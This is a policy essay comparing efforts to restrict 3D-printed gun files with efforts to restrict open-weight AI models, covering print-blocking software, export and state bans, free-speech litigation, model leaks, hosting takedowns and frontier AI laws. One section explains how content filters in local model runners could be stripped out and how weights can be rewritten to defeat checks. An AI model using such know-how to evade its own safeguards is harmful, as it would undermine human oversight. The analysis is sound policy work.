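The software wrongly blocks about 105 prints for every one it blocks correctly. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

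Identifying gun parts would be difficult, because a part's shape does not show what it is for. Weinberg notes that a gun component can look a lot like part of a door hinge or a tool housing. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, uses a hand drill model as an example. Allowing it would let gun designers imitate it, but blocking it would stop people from printing drills.

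Someone who makes toys, costumes or machine parts could also see a false alarm every week, while someone who prints vases might never see one. California's exemption for the entertainment industry helps film studios, but EFF points out that independent film-makers and costume hobbyists use the same consumer printers as everyone else.

Having a person check each block would reduce the number of mistaken ones, but a reviewer would have to check 10,094 blocked designs to find 95 gun parts. Users would also have to upload those designs, even if the software ran on their own computers. Alternatively, users could be allowed to override a block themselves, as DJI allowed in its enhanced warning zones, but the block would then be only a warning.

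Delaying the printing of a hundred toys might be justified if it prevented one shooting. But 95 correct blocks would prevent fewer than 95 guns, because some of the people blocked would alter the file, use an older printer or buy a gun instead.

### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Copiers and image-editing programs have blocked the copying of banknotes for decades. Many colour copiers do this partly by detecting a small pattern of five rings that central banks print on their notes. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out the pattern in 2002. In 2003, Adobe voluntarily added a banknote detector to Photoshop, using software from a group of central banks.

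Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* identifies the basic difference, that a currency has a fixed design while weapon parts can take many shapes. Banknotes come in a limited number of designs, and a central bank can put a mark on each that hardly ever appears elsewhere. If the mark appeared by accident in one in ten million innocent jobs, the chance of wrongly blocking any of a million such jobs would be only about 10%. But designers of gun files will not add a mark to help printers recognise their files.

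A forger also has much less freedom to change the design than someone printing a gun part. A banknote is valuable because it looks like other banknotes, so altering it enough to fool the copier may spoil the forgery. A gun part only has to work. Its critical surfaces must fit the other parts, but much of the rest can change without making the gun less dangerous.

Banknote detection shows that manufacturers can build a content check into millions of machines without annoying many people, but not that they could do the same for a category of objects defined by function.

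### Checks in the software that runs a model

For a locally run model, the equivalent of the slicer is the program that loads and runs the weights, such as llama.cpp or Ollama. It converts the user's request into tokens, passes them through the model and converts the output back into words. Because it handles the full text of both the request and the answer, it is the natural place for a content check. A second, smaller model could screen both and block anything that looked dangerous. Meta has published the Llama Guard series of models for this purpose.

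Harmful text is even harder to define than gun parts. A printed frame has to fit standard metal components, but a phishing email can use exactly the words a real bank would, and attackers and defenders often need the same code. A harmful project can also consist of many requests that each look ordinary.

Companies that run closed models face the same difficulty, but they can look at an account's behaviour over several weeks, compare it with other accounts and ask an employee to review a suspicious case. A check on a private computer would have to classify requests without this help, usually from one conversation. It would also face the base-rate problem, since nearly all requests are harmless. If it wrongly refused 1% of them, someone who made 50 requests a day would get a wrong refusal about every other day and would soon look for a program without the check.

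That program would be easy to find. Llama.cpp and Ollama are open source, so anyone can read the code, change it and publish the result. Someone could delete the check and share the altered program within hours of the check's release, and the versions people already have would keep working without it. Weinberg predicts the same for 3D printers. Many of them grew out of open-source projects, and their owners are used to replacing the built-in software.

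But a printer mandate is easier to enforce than a similar rule for the programs that run AI models. New York and California can regulate the sale of a physical machine, and the manufacturer can make it reject unsigned jobs. The programs that run models are usually free, and some of their contributors live in other countries. A government could require companies to include a check in the programs they distribute, but making the check hard to remove would conflict with open-source licences, which allow people to modify the code. To enforce the rule against users, the government would have to require computers that run only approved software, as games consoles do. That would affect nearly everything people do with their computers, while restricting a 3D printer affects only one hobby or workshop.

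Checks in these programs are still useful where someone other than the user controls the machine. A school or company can install a version with a content filter and prevent pupils or staff from replacing it. Sellers already have a commercial reason to offer such versions, so the law probably doesn't need to require them.

### What a chip can infer about the text

A check built into the processor would be harder to remove, but a processor running a language model, much like a printer following a list of movements, receives instructions that don't identify what it is producing. The program gives it large tables of numbers to multiply. This produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the program uses the scores to pick the next token. Nothing in the arithmetic is labelled as English, computer code or biology.

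From the size of the tables, the flow of data to and from memory, and the power it draws, a chip could estimate:

- whether it is running a language model
- roughly how large the model is
- how quickly the model is producing tokens
- perhaps whether somebody is training the model or only using it

None of this distinguishes a ransom note from a harmless letter of the same length. In many recent models, different tokens activate different parts of the network, so the pattern of memory use depends slightly on the content. Interpreting that pattern would require detailed knowledge of the model.

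A chip maker could try to recover the text from the numbers that stand for words, but the chip would have to interpret it with worse information than the software has. The chip would need the vocabulary of every model in use, a way to find the right numbers in memory, and a second model to judge what the text meant. Even then, people can store the same model in many equivalent forms, as the critics of *Deep Ignorance* did when they rewrote a model's weights without changing its answers.

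Nvidia tried something simpler in February 2021, when it announced that a new graphics card, the RTX 3060, would detect when its owner was using it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halve its mining speed. The company wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, it accidentally released software that removed the limit. It put a stronger limit on later cards, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its program could mine at full speed on most of them.

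Ethereum mining was easy to single out, as a banknote is, because it was one well-known calculation that hardly anyone performed for another reason. Nvidia also controlled both the chip and its official software. Its limit on mining still lasted little more than a year against people who stood to make money by getting around it, so a limit on dangerous text is unlikely to do better.

A more practical design would leave the content check in the software and use the chip only to verify that the software is an approved version. Some data-centre chips can already prove to a remote customer which software they are running. This could help a cloud company show that its safeguards are on. On a home computer, the design would work like a printer that accepts only signed jobs, and would stop researchers and hobbyists from running programs they wrote themselves. Only new chips would have the check,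 so people could avoid it for years by using old ones.

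## Bans on sharing gun files

Printer checks are meant to recognise a gun file when somebody uses it. American governments had already spent years trying to stop people from getting the files at all. The federal government used arms export law, and New Jersey and California later made it illegal to give gun files to most of their residents. These efforts have led to many court rulings, but there is very little evidence about their effect on crime.

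### The Liberator files and the State Department

Cody Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, was already posting designs for gun parts on its website, DEFCAD, when it released the Liberator pistol in May 2013. According to Reason's *3-D Printed Gun's Blueprints Downloaded 100,000 Times Already*, a developer at the group told *Forbes* that people had downloaded the pistol's files about 100,000 times in two days, and that the files were ten times as popular as those for any earlier part. The count is the group's own, and it must include reporters, repeat downloads and people who only wanted to look. Motherboard noted that week that there was no sign of people printing the gun.

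On 8 May, the State Department asked Defense Distributed to remove the files, according to a later account by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require a licence to export weapons or technical data about them. In its view, posting a design on a public website could count as exporting it, because people abroad could download it. In its letter, the department told the group to treat the files as controlled until officials made a final decision, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*.

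Wilson took down the Liberator and nine other files, but told *Forbes* that removing them from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard". Copies had already reached file-sharing sites, and The Washington Times (2016) reported three years later that the group's files were still widely available elsewhere. The department could pressure the Texas group, but it had no practical way to find everyone who held a copy.

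According to EFF, which supported Defense Distributed in court, officials then took nearly two years to decide whether the files needed a licence, and did so only after the group had sued. They concluded that most of the files needed one. EFF also objected that publishers could not challenge a refusal in court. This should worry even people who want gun files banned, since a provisional letter with no deadline had worked as a ban for nearly two years without anyone having to justify it.

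In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the lawsuit continued. It did not decide whether the files were speech, but instead compared the harm of each possible mistake. If the court wrongly kept the files offline, the group would lose some time, but if it wrongly allowed publication, foreign users could keep the files permanently. This reasoning is strong for a new design but much weaker for the Liberator, which foreign users could already get from other sites.

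### A settlement, a court order and a new set of rules

In April 2018, the government was still arguing that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month it settled with Defense Distributed and abandoned that position, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). It agreed to change the Munitions List, which defines what ITAR covers, so that the group could publish its gun files immediately. The change took effect on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the change.

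Defense Distributed had put its files back online for only a few days, but by the time of Lasnik's order, the Firearms Policy Coalition and other gun-rights groups had posted copies on their own website. From August to November, Defense Distributed took orders through its website and mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards, according to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a ruling on a later case. The federal restriction concerned exports, and Lasnik had pointed out that the group could still send files to people within the United States.

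Lasnik (2019), in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, ruled that the change to the list was unlawful and cancelled it. By then, the government had prepared to move most civilian firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's rules, which cover commercial goods that may also have military uses. The move took effect on 9 March 2020, but a new injunction that 22 states and the District of Columbia had sought kept the gun files on the State Department's list (Everytown, *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D Printed Firearms Files*).

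The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted that injunction in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Judge Ryan Nelson's majority opinion held that Congress had not given courts the power to review what belongs on the Munitions List, so the majority did not have to consider whether moving the files was wise. Judge Robert Whaley dissented. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) took over control of the files when the injunction ended that May.

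The Commerce Department usually doesn't regulate information that anyone can find online, but it requires an export licence to openly post a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The same rule covers such files for a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the firearm. The states had warned that the move "would effectively deregulate" gun files, according to Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*.

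Their worry makes most sense if "ready" has a narrow meaning. A slicer normally has to convert a design before a printer can follow it, so a publisher can argue that the design alone isn't ready for the machine. In its own lawsuit, Defense Distributed described its design files as not ready for a printer and its manufacturing files as ready. The distinction may decide a legal case, even though converting the file is only a minor inconvenience for someone who owns a printer.

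Neither set of export rules prevents Americans from sharing gun files with each other inside the United States. A ban on that would have to come from Congress or the states.

### New Jersey's ban

New Jersey's attorney general wrote to Defense Distributed in July 2018, while the settlement was taking effect. He threatened to sue under the state's public nuisance and negligence laws unless the group stopped publishing gun files for use by New Jersey residents. He also urged the group's internet providers to drop it, according to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

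In November, New Jersey's legislature created two crimes, which normally carry five to ten years in prison. The first is using a 3D printer to make a gun, magazine or gun component without a manufacturer's licence. The second is distributing a digital model, or similar code, "that may be used to program" a 3D printer to make any of these items, if the recipient is in the state and unlicensed.

The distribution offence depends on where the recipient is and whether they have a licence. The sender can be anywhere and does not have to make money. "Distribute" includes selling, lending, displaying, advertising and making available online, and attempts also count. It also includes mailing, which Defense Distributed had been doing since August. The offence doesn't apply to a resident who only has a copy, or to text files that discuss firearms law. Licensed manufacturers can receive gun files, but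 there is no exception for journalists or researchers.

Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 with a screening system. It now sends its files by encrypted transfer and turns away anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence. A state with about 3% of the country's population therefore changed how a hostile company in Texas does business. But the company still serves the other 49 states, and any customer could pass a file to someone in New Jersey, at the risk of prosecution.

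### Which publishers comply

Defense Distributed has repeatedly complied with governments it opposed. It took down its files in 2013 and 2018, and it has screened recipients since 2020. The company is easy to pursue because it has an address and a well-known founder. By its account, New Jersey's attorney general singled out Wilson and his supporters at the signing ceremony for the 2018 law and warned, "we will come after you." A company trying to overturn a law also has a good reason not to break it in the meantime.

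California has had less success with publishers who were just as easy to identify. Since 2023, it has prohibited the distribution of these files to people without a manufacturer's licence. In February 2026 the state and San Francisco's city attorney sued two Florida companies, the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPEW, and three men who help run them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes what happened when an analyst visited the group's pages from a computer in California:

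| Date | What the analyst downloaded |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Every file available, more than 200 |
| March 2025 | The new designs added since |
| January 2026 | Every file available, more than 240 |

The January files included more than 150 designs for guns and prohibited accessories. The state alleges that the download pages neither blocked Californians nor required a licence. Its investigators used one design to make a working pistol in about a day. No court has tested these claims yet, but the downloads should be easy to prove.

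California's law relies on lawsuits and civil penalties rather than prison, and the state did not sue until 2026, so the publishers may have thought the risk was small. They also live in Florida, which has no such ban. CTRLPEW and others have responded by filing a civil-rights case against the Californian officials in a federal court in Florida (CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026)). So a state can threaten a publisher whose name and address it knows, but the publisher may not obey until the threat is serious.

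Prosecutors cannot make that threat to an anonymous publisher until they identify him. The Gatalog Foundation grew out of an unincorporated association, Deterrence Dispensed, and registered as a company only in 2021. If California wins large penalties, some designers may decide that registering a company was a mistake and go back to working under pseudonyms. California quotes the group as wanting its finished files to "live forever", so the group has clearly thought about how the files might outlast it.

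### Screening by design websites

Thingiverse, a large free library of 3D designs, began removing designs for gun parts without a court order. MakerBot, which then owned the site, took down several in December 2012, after the Sandy Hook school shooting. Wilson's group launched DEFCAD as an alternative, and Smithsonian Magazine described it as a place for designs that Thingiverse had banned. In 2025, after pressure from Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg, Thingiverse agreed to use automated detection of gun designs as well.

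Screening for gun parts is easier for a design website than for print-blocking software. Both may confuse a gun part with a hinge, but the website also has the title, description, photographs and uploader's history, and a moderator can review the design. The website needs to check a design only once, rather than each time somebody prints it. If it blocks a design by mistake, one uploader has to complain, but nobody's printer stops working.

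Disguising a file is also less useful on a public website. A designer who labels a pistol frame as a door handle may get it past the filter, but people looking for a pistol frame won't find it unless he tells them where it is. Screening can therefore keep gun files away from people browsing for toys and spare parts, even if it misses some.

Banning gun files from a general-purpose platform does little to stop people who are looking for a gun, because they can go to a website that welcomes the files. DEFCAD was an early example of gun files moving to a new site, and it became far more famous than the few gun parts on Thingiverse had been. Not every general-purpose platform bans these designs. The Gatalog's download pages were on a video- and file-sharing service that California chose not to sue.

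### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict speech, so anyone who challenges a ban on gun files will argue that the files are speech. A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the court decides whether the government has a good enough reason for the restriction. For laws aimed at what code does, courts have used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas without restricting much more speech than necessary.

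Most of the earlier cases were about encryption and DVDs. They depended partly on the difference between source code, which programmers write and can read, and object code, the translation that a computer runs.

| Case | Code | When the First Amendment covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Encryption | When people use source code to express ideas | Professor won, but the court later withdrew the opinion |
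| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption | Whenever it is source code | Sent back for intermediate scrutiny |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Unlocking DVDs | When it conveys information to someone who can read it | Restriction survived |
| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Gun files | When the challenger shows an expressive use | Case dismissed |

In *Bernstein*, the judges had evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The *Junger* court did not ask for such evidence. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It thought judges should consider what the code does only later, when deciding whether the government may restrict it.

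The *Corley* judges reasoned that a programmer sharing code with another programmer was speaking in the constitutional sense, but a person giving commands to a computer was not. They still upheld the restriction, because it applied to the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not to any idea in it. A court can therefore agree that code is speech and still allow a government to ban its distribution.

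### The Third Circuit's ruling on New Jersey

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for a three-judge panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but courts cannot assume it does, because all code has a function and some code has no other purpose. Anyone challenging a law must show that the particular use of code it restricts communicates ideas.

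Krause rejected the comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without anyone reading it. She also quoted the legal scholar Orin Kerr's remark that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, though that doesn't give people a right to kick each other. She considered aeronautical charts a closer comparison. They contain plenty of information, but courts have treated them as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

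Under the ruling, a court should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, its purpose, what it communicates, if anything, and who is communicating with whom. Defense Distributed and its co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, lost because their complaint lacked these facts. It listed file formats and the guns they related to, but did not explain which files New Jersey had banned or how anyone used them. The plaintiffs asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but declined the lower court's invitation to add details.

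The plaintiffs' other claims failed too. They argued that "may be used" was too vague for a criminal law, since a file useless to one programmer may be useful to another. Krause replied that the offence depends on what the file can do, which a jury can decide from evidence, and not on anyone's skill. Their claim under the constitutional right to bear arms failed because they had not named anyone the law had stopped from printing a gun.

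Both sides have mischaracterized the decision. The court never decided whether gun files are speech, or whether the ban would survive if they are, although Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) suggests that New Jersey won the constitutional argument. The court did set an important rule by requiring the challenger to prove expressive use. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) instead blames "legal technicalities", and Wilson told Courthouse News that the judges had purposefully evaded the question. Two weeks after the decision, a federal court in Florida found that rule persuasive and refused CTRLPEW's request for temporary protection, as Defense Distributed itself reports.

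The same gun file could pass the Third Circuit's test in one setting and fail it in another. The Gatalog runs a testing programme in which designers share unfinished files. If one sends a draft to another and they argue about how to improve it, they are communicating through the file much as the programmers in *Corley* were. The finished version comes with printer settings and assembly instructions, so that a stranger can build the gun successfully. That is more like the aeronautical chart. New Jersey's law applies to both if the recipient is there and has no licence, so a designer who wants to discuss drafts would probably make a better challenger than a publisher with a download page. (The test would be at least as awkward for model weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads source code.)

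### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take it on 10 August. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response in September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, No. 26-184 (2026). As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case. Requesting a response is a mild sign of interest, but the Court still turns down most petitions for which it does so.

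Even if the Court takes the case, it may not decide how free-speech protections apply to code. The petition also asks which court should hear the case. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit held the next year that the transfer was wrong, but the New Jersey court has repeatedly refused to send the case back. The justices could settle that dispute and leave the speech question to a court in Texas.

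On speech, the challengers are right that the Third Circuit disagrees with *Junger*, since Krause said so openly. Their claim that she broke a broad consensus is less convincing, because *Bernstein* relied on evidence of how cryptographers used code and *Corley* on who was reading it, and both fit her approach fairly well. Even if the challengers won, they would establish only that the First Amendment covers the files. New Jersey could still defend its ban under intermediate scrutiny, as the government did successfully in *Corley*.

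### Effects on access and on crime

The bans have made gun files somewhat less convenient to obtain, but not hard to get. The Liberator's files remained available after the State Department's letter, and California's analyst downloaded a whole library of gun files while a state ban was in force. People in New Jersey can no longer get files directly from Defense Distributed. California's complaint describes only downloads made in California, but if the Gatalog's pages really had no licence check, people in New Jersey could probably download from them too.

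The effect on crime is much harder to judge, because few people who download a gun file go on to make a gun, and fewer use one in a crime. The available figures mostly cover other kinds of weapons. The California Attorney General reports that police recovered 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 ghost guns and conversion devices a year from 2021 to 2025. Many of these came from kits, and the state began including conversion devices only in 2024.

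San Francisco's figures are more informative. Police there recovered about 40 guns with printed parts between 2022 and 2025, among hundreds of ghost guns. A ban on files could have prevented only the guns with printed parts, and there were so few that even a substantial effect would be hard to detect. A drop from ten a year to seven, for example, could easily be chance.

California believes that stricter rules on gun kits made printing guns more attractive. If so, printed guns could become more common after a ban on files even if the ban prevented some. New Jersey's November 2018 law also restricted buying parts to make untraceable guns, so comparing the years before and after it cannot isolate the effect of the ban on files. A useful study would count printed guns separately and compare New Jersey with a state that had similar rules on kits without a ban on files, but nobody seems to have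 published one.

### Whether it matters that files are harder to find

Supporters of the bans can reasonably reply that a rule can be worthwhile without removing every copy. Many people give up when something takes effort, and they may not search obscure websites for a file they could once download easily from a famous one. But the people who give up easily are probably also the least likely to finish making a gun.

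Suppose that 1,000 people in a state would download a gun file from a well-known site in a given year. The state closes the site to them, and 300 don't bother to look elsewhere. Suppose also that only 1% of those 300 would ever have finished a gun, compared with 10% of the 700 who keep looking. The ban has reduced access by 30%, but it has prevented 3 guns out of 73:

3 / (3 + 70) ≈ 4%

These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be smaller. As with print-blocking software, teenagers are the most plausible exception. In February 2024, police in Santa Rosa, California, arrested a 14-year-old boy accused of making guns with a 3D printer. If the accusation is true, California's law apparently didn't stop him from getting a design, but we can't tell from one case how many others lost interest.

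Publicity can also undermine a ban. The State Department's demand was news around the world within days of the Liberator's release, and it probably led more people to look for the files. Thingiverse can remove a design without drawing that kind of attention, but a government that sues a publisher has to act in public.

The better argument for pursuing prominent publishers is that files already in circulation don't improve unless someone works on them. The Liberator is still available, but its design is the same one that police found dangerous to the user. Later designs are better because organised groups tested them, corrected mistakes and wrote instructions. According to California, the Gatalog's leaders approve each design before release, and the group sells merchandise and parts kits and accepts donations to help fund its work. A ban that cut off this income and made it harder for designers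 to cooperate might slow the development of better printed guns, even if every existing file stayed online.

Closing a major publisher might not slow new designs for long, since volunteers developed them as an informal association before they had a company. But a slowdown would be easier to detect than a change in crime. Researchers could record how often new designs appear and how well they work before and after the closure. If California's lawsuit succeeds, it may give them the chance to do this.

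## Restricting the release and hosting of model files

A government may never find the anonymous designer of a gun file, but it knows which few organisations can train a leading AI model. It can therefore restrict model files by regulating those developers before release or the websites that host the files afterwards, though regulating the websites is much less likely to work.

### How a model file spreads

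A developer usually releases an open-weight model by uploading it to Hugging Face, sometimes behind a form that users must fill in first. Anyone who downloads the files can upload them somewhere else, and people soon publish altered versions. Many of these are simply smaller. A model's size in bytes is roughly

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

so a model with 65 billion parameters takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 33 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed version is slightly less accurate but runs on a much cheaper machine.

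Someone who fine-tunes a model can publish either the full modified model or only an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original. A common kind of adapter stores the changes to a d × d table of weights as the product of two smaller tables, one d × r and the other r × d. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Adapters are therefore easy to share, but each one is useless without the model it adjusts.

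Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. That July, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Download counts, such as the three million a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss, don't reliably show how many people use a model, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly and the counts exclude copies on other sites.

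### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta began releasing the weights of its first LLaMA models, intending to give them only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People shared them through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from each other without a central host. Meta sent removal requests to sites such as GitHub, but there was no company it could ask to shut down the BitTorrent copies.

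Within two weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned that model to follow instructions for less than $600. By July, Meta was offering the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone.

The leak did little obvious harm, since those models were far weaker than today's, but it shows how hard it is to share weights with a large group and keep them private. Suppose that each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files, whether on purpose or through a stolen password. If n people receive them, and their chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

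1 − 0.995ⁿ

or about 5% for 10 recipients and more than 99% for 1,000. A developer that wants outsiders to study a dangerous model should give the weights to very few people, or let researchers work with the model on its own servers.

### What hosts can remove

Hugging Face has occasionally blocked models. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive part of 4chan. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

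The evidence about image models is better. In a 2025 study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to produce pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants depicted women, and many were evidently meant for sexual images. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but a file that reproduces someone's face can be used for innocent portraits as well as sexual images, so the rule was hard to apply to the files themselves.

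Payment companies influenced Civitai more than its critics did. Under pressure from these companies, the site tightened its rules and, in May 2025, banned all models of real people. Its card processor dropped it the same month. In July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

If the two counts are roughly comparable, about one in seven of the models reappeared on the largest alternative site. Others probably went to places that reporters didn't search. People browsing Civitai could no longer come across a model of a classmate or an actress, which may have deterred some casual users. The ban would not have deterred anyone willing to make a new adapter, which could take as few as 20 photographs, the Oxford team found. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban.

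Similarly, when Thingiverse removed files for gun parts, they moved to a site that welcomed them. Pressure through payment companies is also limited, because it works only on hosts that need to take payments, and sharing files over BitTorrent doesn't require any.

A gun file fits in an email, but a model with three trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and few volunteers want to store and distribute that much data. This does not make the largest models much easier to suppress, because anyone with servers powerful enough to run one can also afford to store a copy. An American order to Hugging Face would not remove Chinese models from the internet either, because Alibaba runs its own large hosting site, ModelScope.

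Hosts can do more about careless users than about determined ones. They can label models that have had their safeguards removed, check uploads for malicious code, and keep sexual deepfake tools out of search results. These measures are useful, but they come too late to keep a dangerous model from someone who is looking for it.

### Why developers are a better target

Volunteers can improve a gun design without help from its original publisher, but they can do much less to improve a model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that even a brilliant outside engineer could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta published the weights but not the training data. Outsiders can fine-tune the weights, but for a large advance they usually have to wait for a well-funded developer to release another model.

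A rule that stopped one dangerous release could therefore have a lasting effect, at least until a competitor caught up. Under voluntary standards, that competitor may not see any danger. The Centre for Future Generations notes that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a potential chemical and biological weapons risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model with higher scores on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so DeepSeek's model may have been safer, but nobody was required to check.

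### Duties in Europe, California and New York

Three laws now place duties on developers of the most advanced models:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for the fullest duties | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and test results, report incidents | Similar to California's |
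| Open weights | No exemption above the threshold | No exemption | No exemption |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European law is the strictest. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk whether or not the weights are open. Below the threshold, open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, worried about how regulators would define "open source". Hardly any leading open-weight model would qualify if developers had to publish their training data, but risky models might avoid scrutiny if publishing the weights were enough.

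The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settled most questions about who qualifies for the exemption. Developers may keep their training data private and still qualify, but they lose the exemption if their licence forbids commercial use or excludes very large companies. Llama 3.2's licence, for example, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, according to Nobel and colleagues.

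The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model might remove it from the official download page and lead European companies to stop using it, but private copies would keep working. De Gregorio makes the same point about monitoring after release, which depends on the developer still being able to see what users do. For open-weight models, the useful duties are those that developers carry out before publication.

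The two American laws rely on disclosure. California defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. But a developer that honestly reports a serious danger can still release the model. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's law.

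Anthropic supported both state laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a regime modelled on aviation safety. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* quotes him as writing that a dangerous model's release should be "blocked or reversed", though a release of open weights can only be blocked.

### Which models the thresholds catch

Developers do not always publish how much computing they used, but a common estimate of the number of operations is

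6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Two open-weight models from 2024 show how much the result can vary:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama is above the European threshold and below the American ones. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much computing and is below all three, although it matched or beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, the model that alarmed many American officials in early 2025.

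Newer models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are much larger and may well cross the European threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of what it can do. The California and New York laws don't allow this, so a developer that trains efficiently could publish a very capable model without having any obligations under them.

### How far the rules reach Chinese developers

The EU's rules apply when a developer makes a model available in Europe, and De Gregorio notes that publishing it on Hugging Face is enough. The rules therefore formally cover Chinese companies. The Commission has some influence over a company such as Alibaba, which has European customers, but much less over a start-up that gives its model away and has no European office.

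American states have even less power over Chinese developers. Alibaba easily passes the revenue threshold, but some smaller developers may not. A state would also have to persuade a court that it could penalise a foreign company for posting a free file. California has struggled to make publishers in Florida comply with its gun-file law, and enforcing a law against a developer in Beijing would be much harder.

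Federal policy has largely not restricted open weights. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of closed models' weights above a computing threshold but exempted open ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The usual reason, as Tech Policy Press puts it, is that nobody can practically contain a model's distribution after publication. Although that is a good reason not to restrict models already published, it is a poor reason to ignore unpublished ones.

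The White House's voluntary testing scheme has the same gap. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House told companies that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities should go to the government for testing before release. Officials may add open-weight models later if those models' abilities jump. It would make more sense to start with open-weight models, since a company can't withdraw them after a mistake as it can a closed model.

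The administration has also considered measures against Chinese models in particular. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, it had neither banned them nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over accusations that they had copied American models. In November, it was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Disclosure might discourage some companies from using the models, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals would not comply.

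### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American law that blocked a release would face a First Amendment challenge. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the amendment covers model weights. The closest guide is the Third Circuit's decision on New Jersey's gun-file ban. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, interprets that decision as a five-factor test of whether people are using code to communicate ideas.

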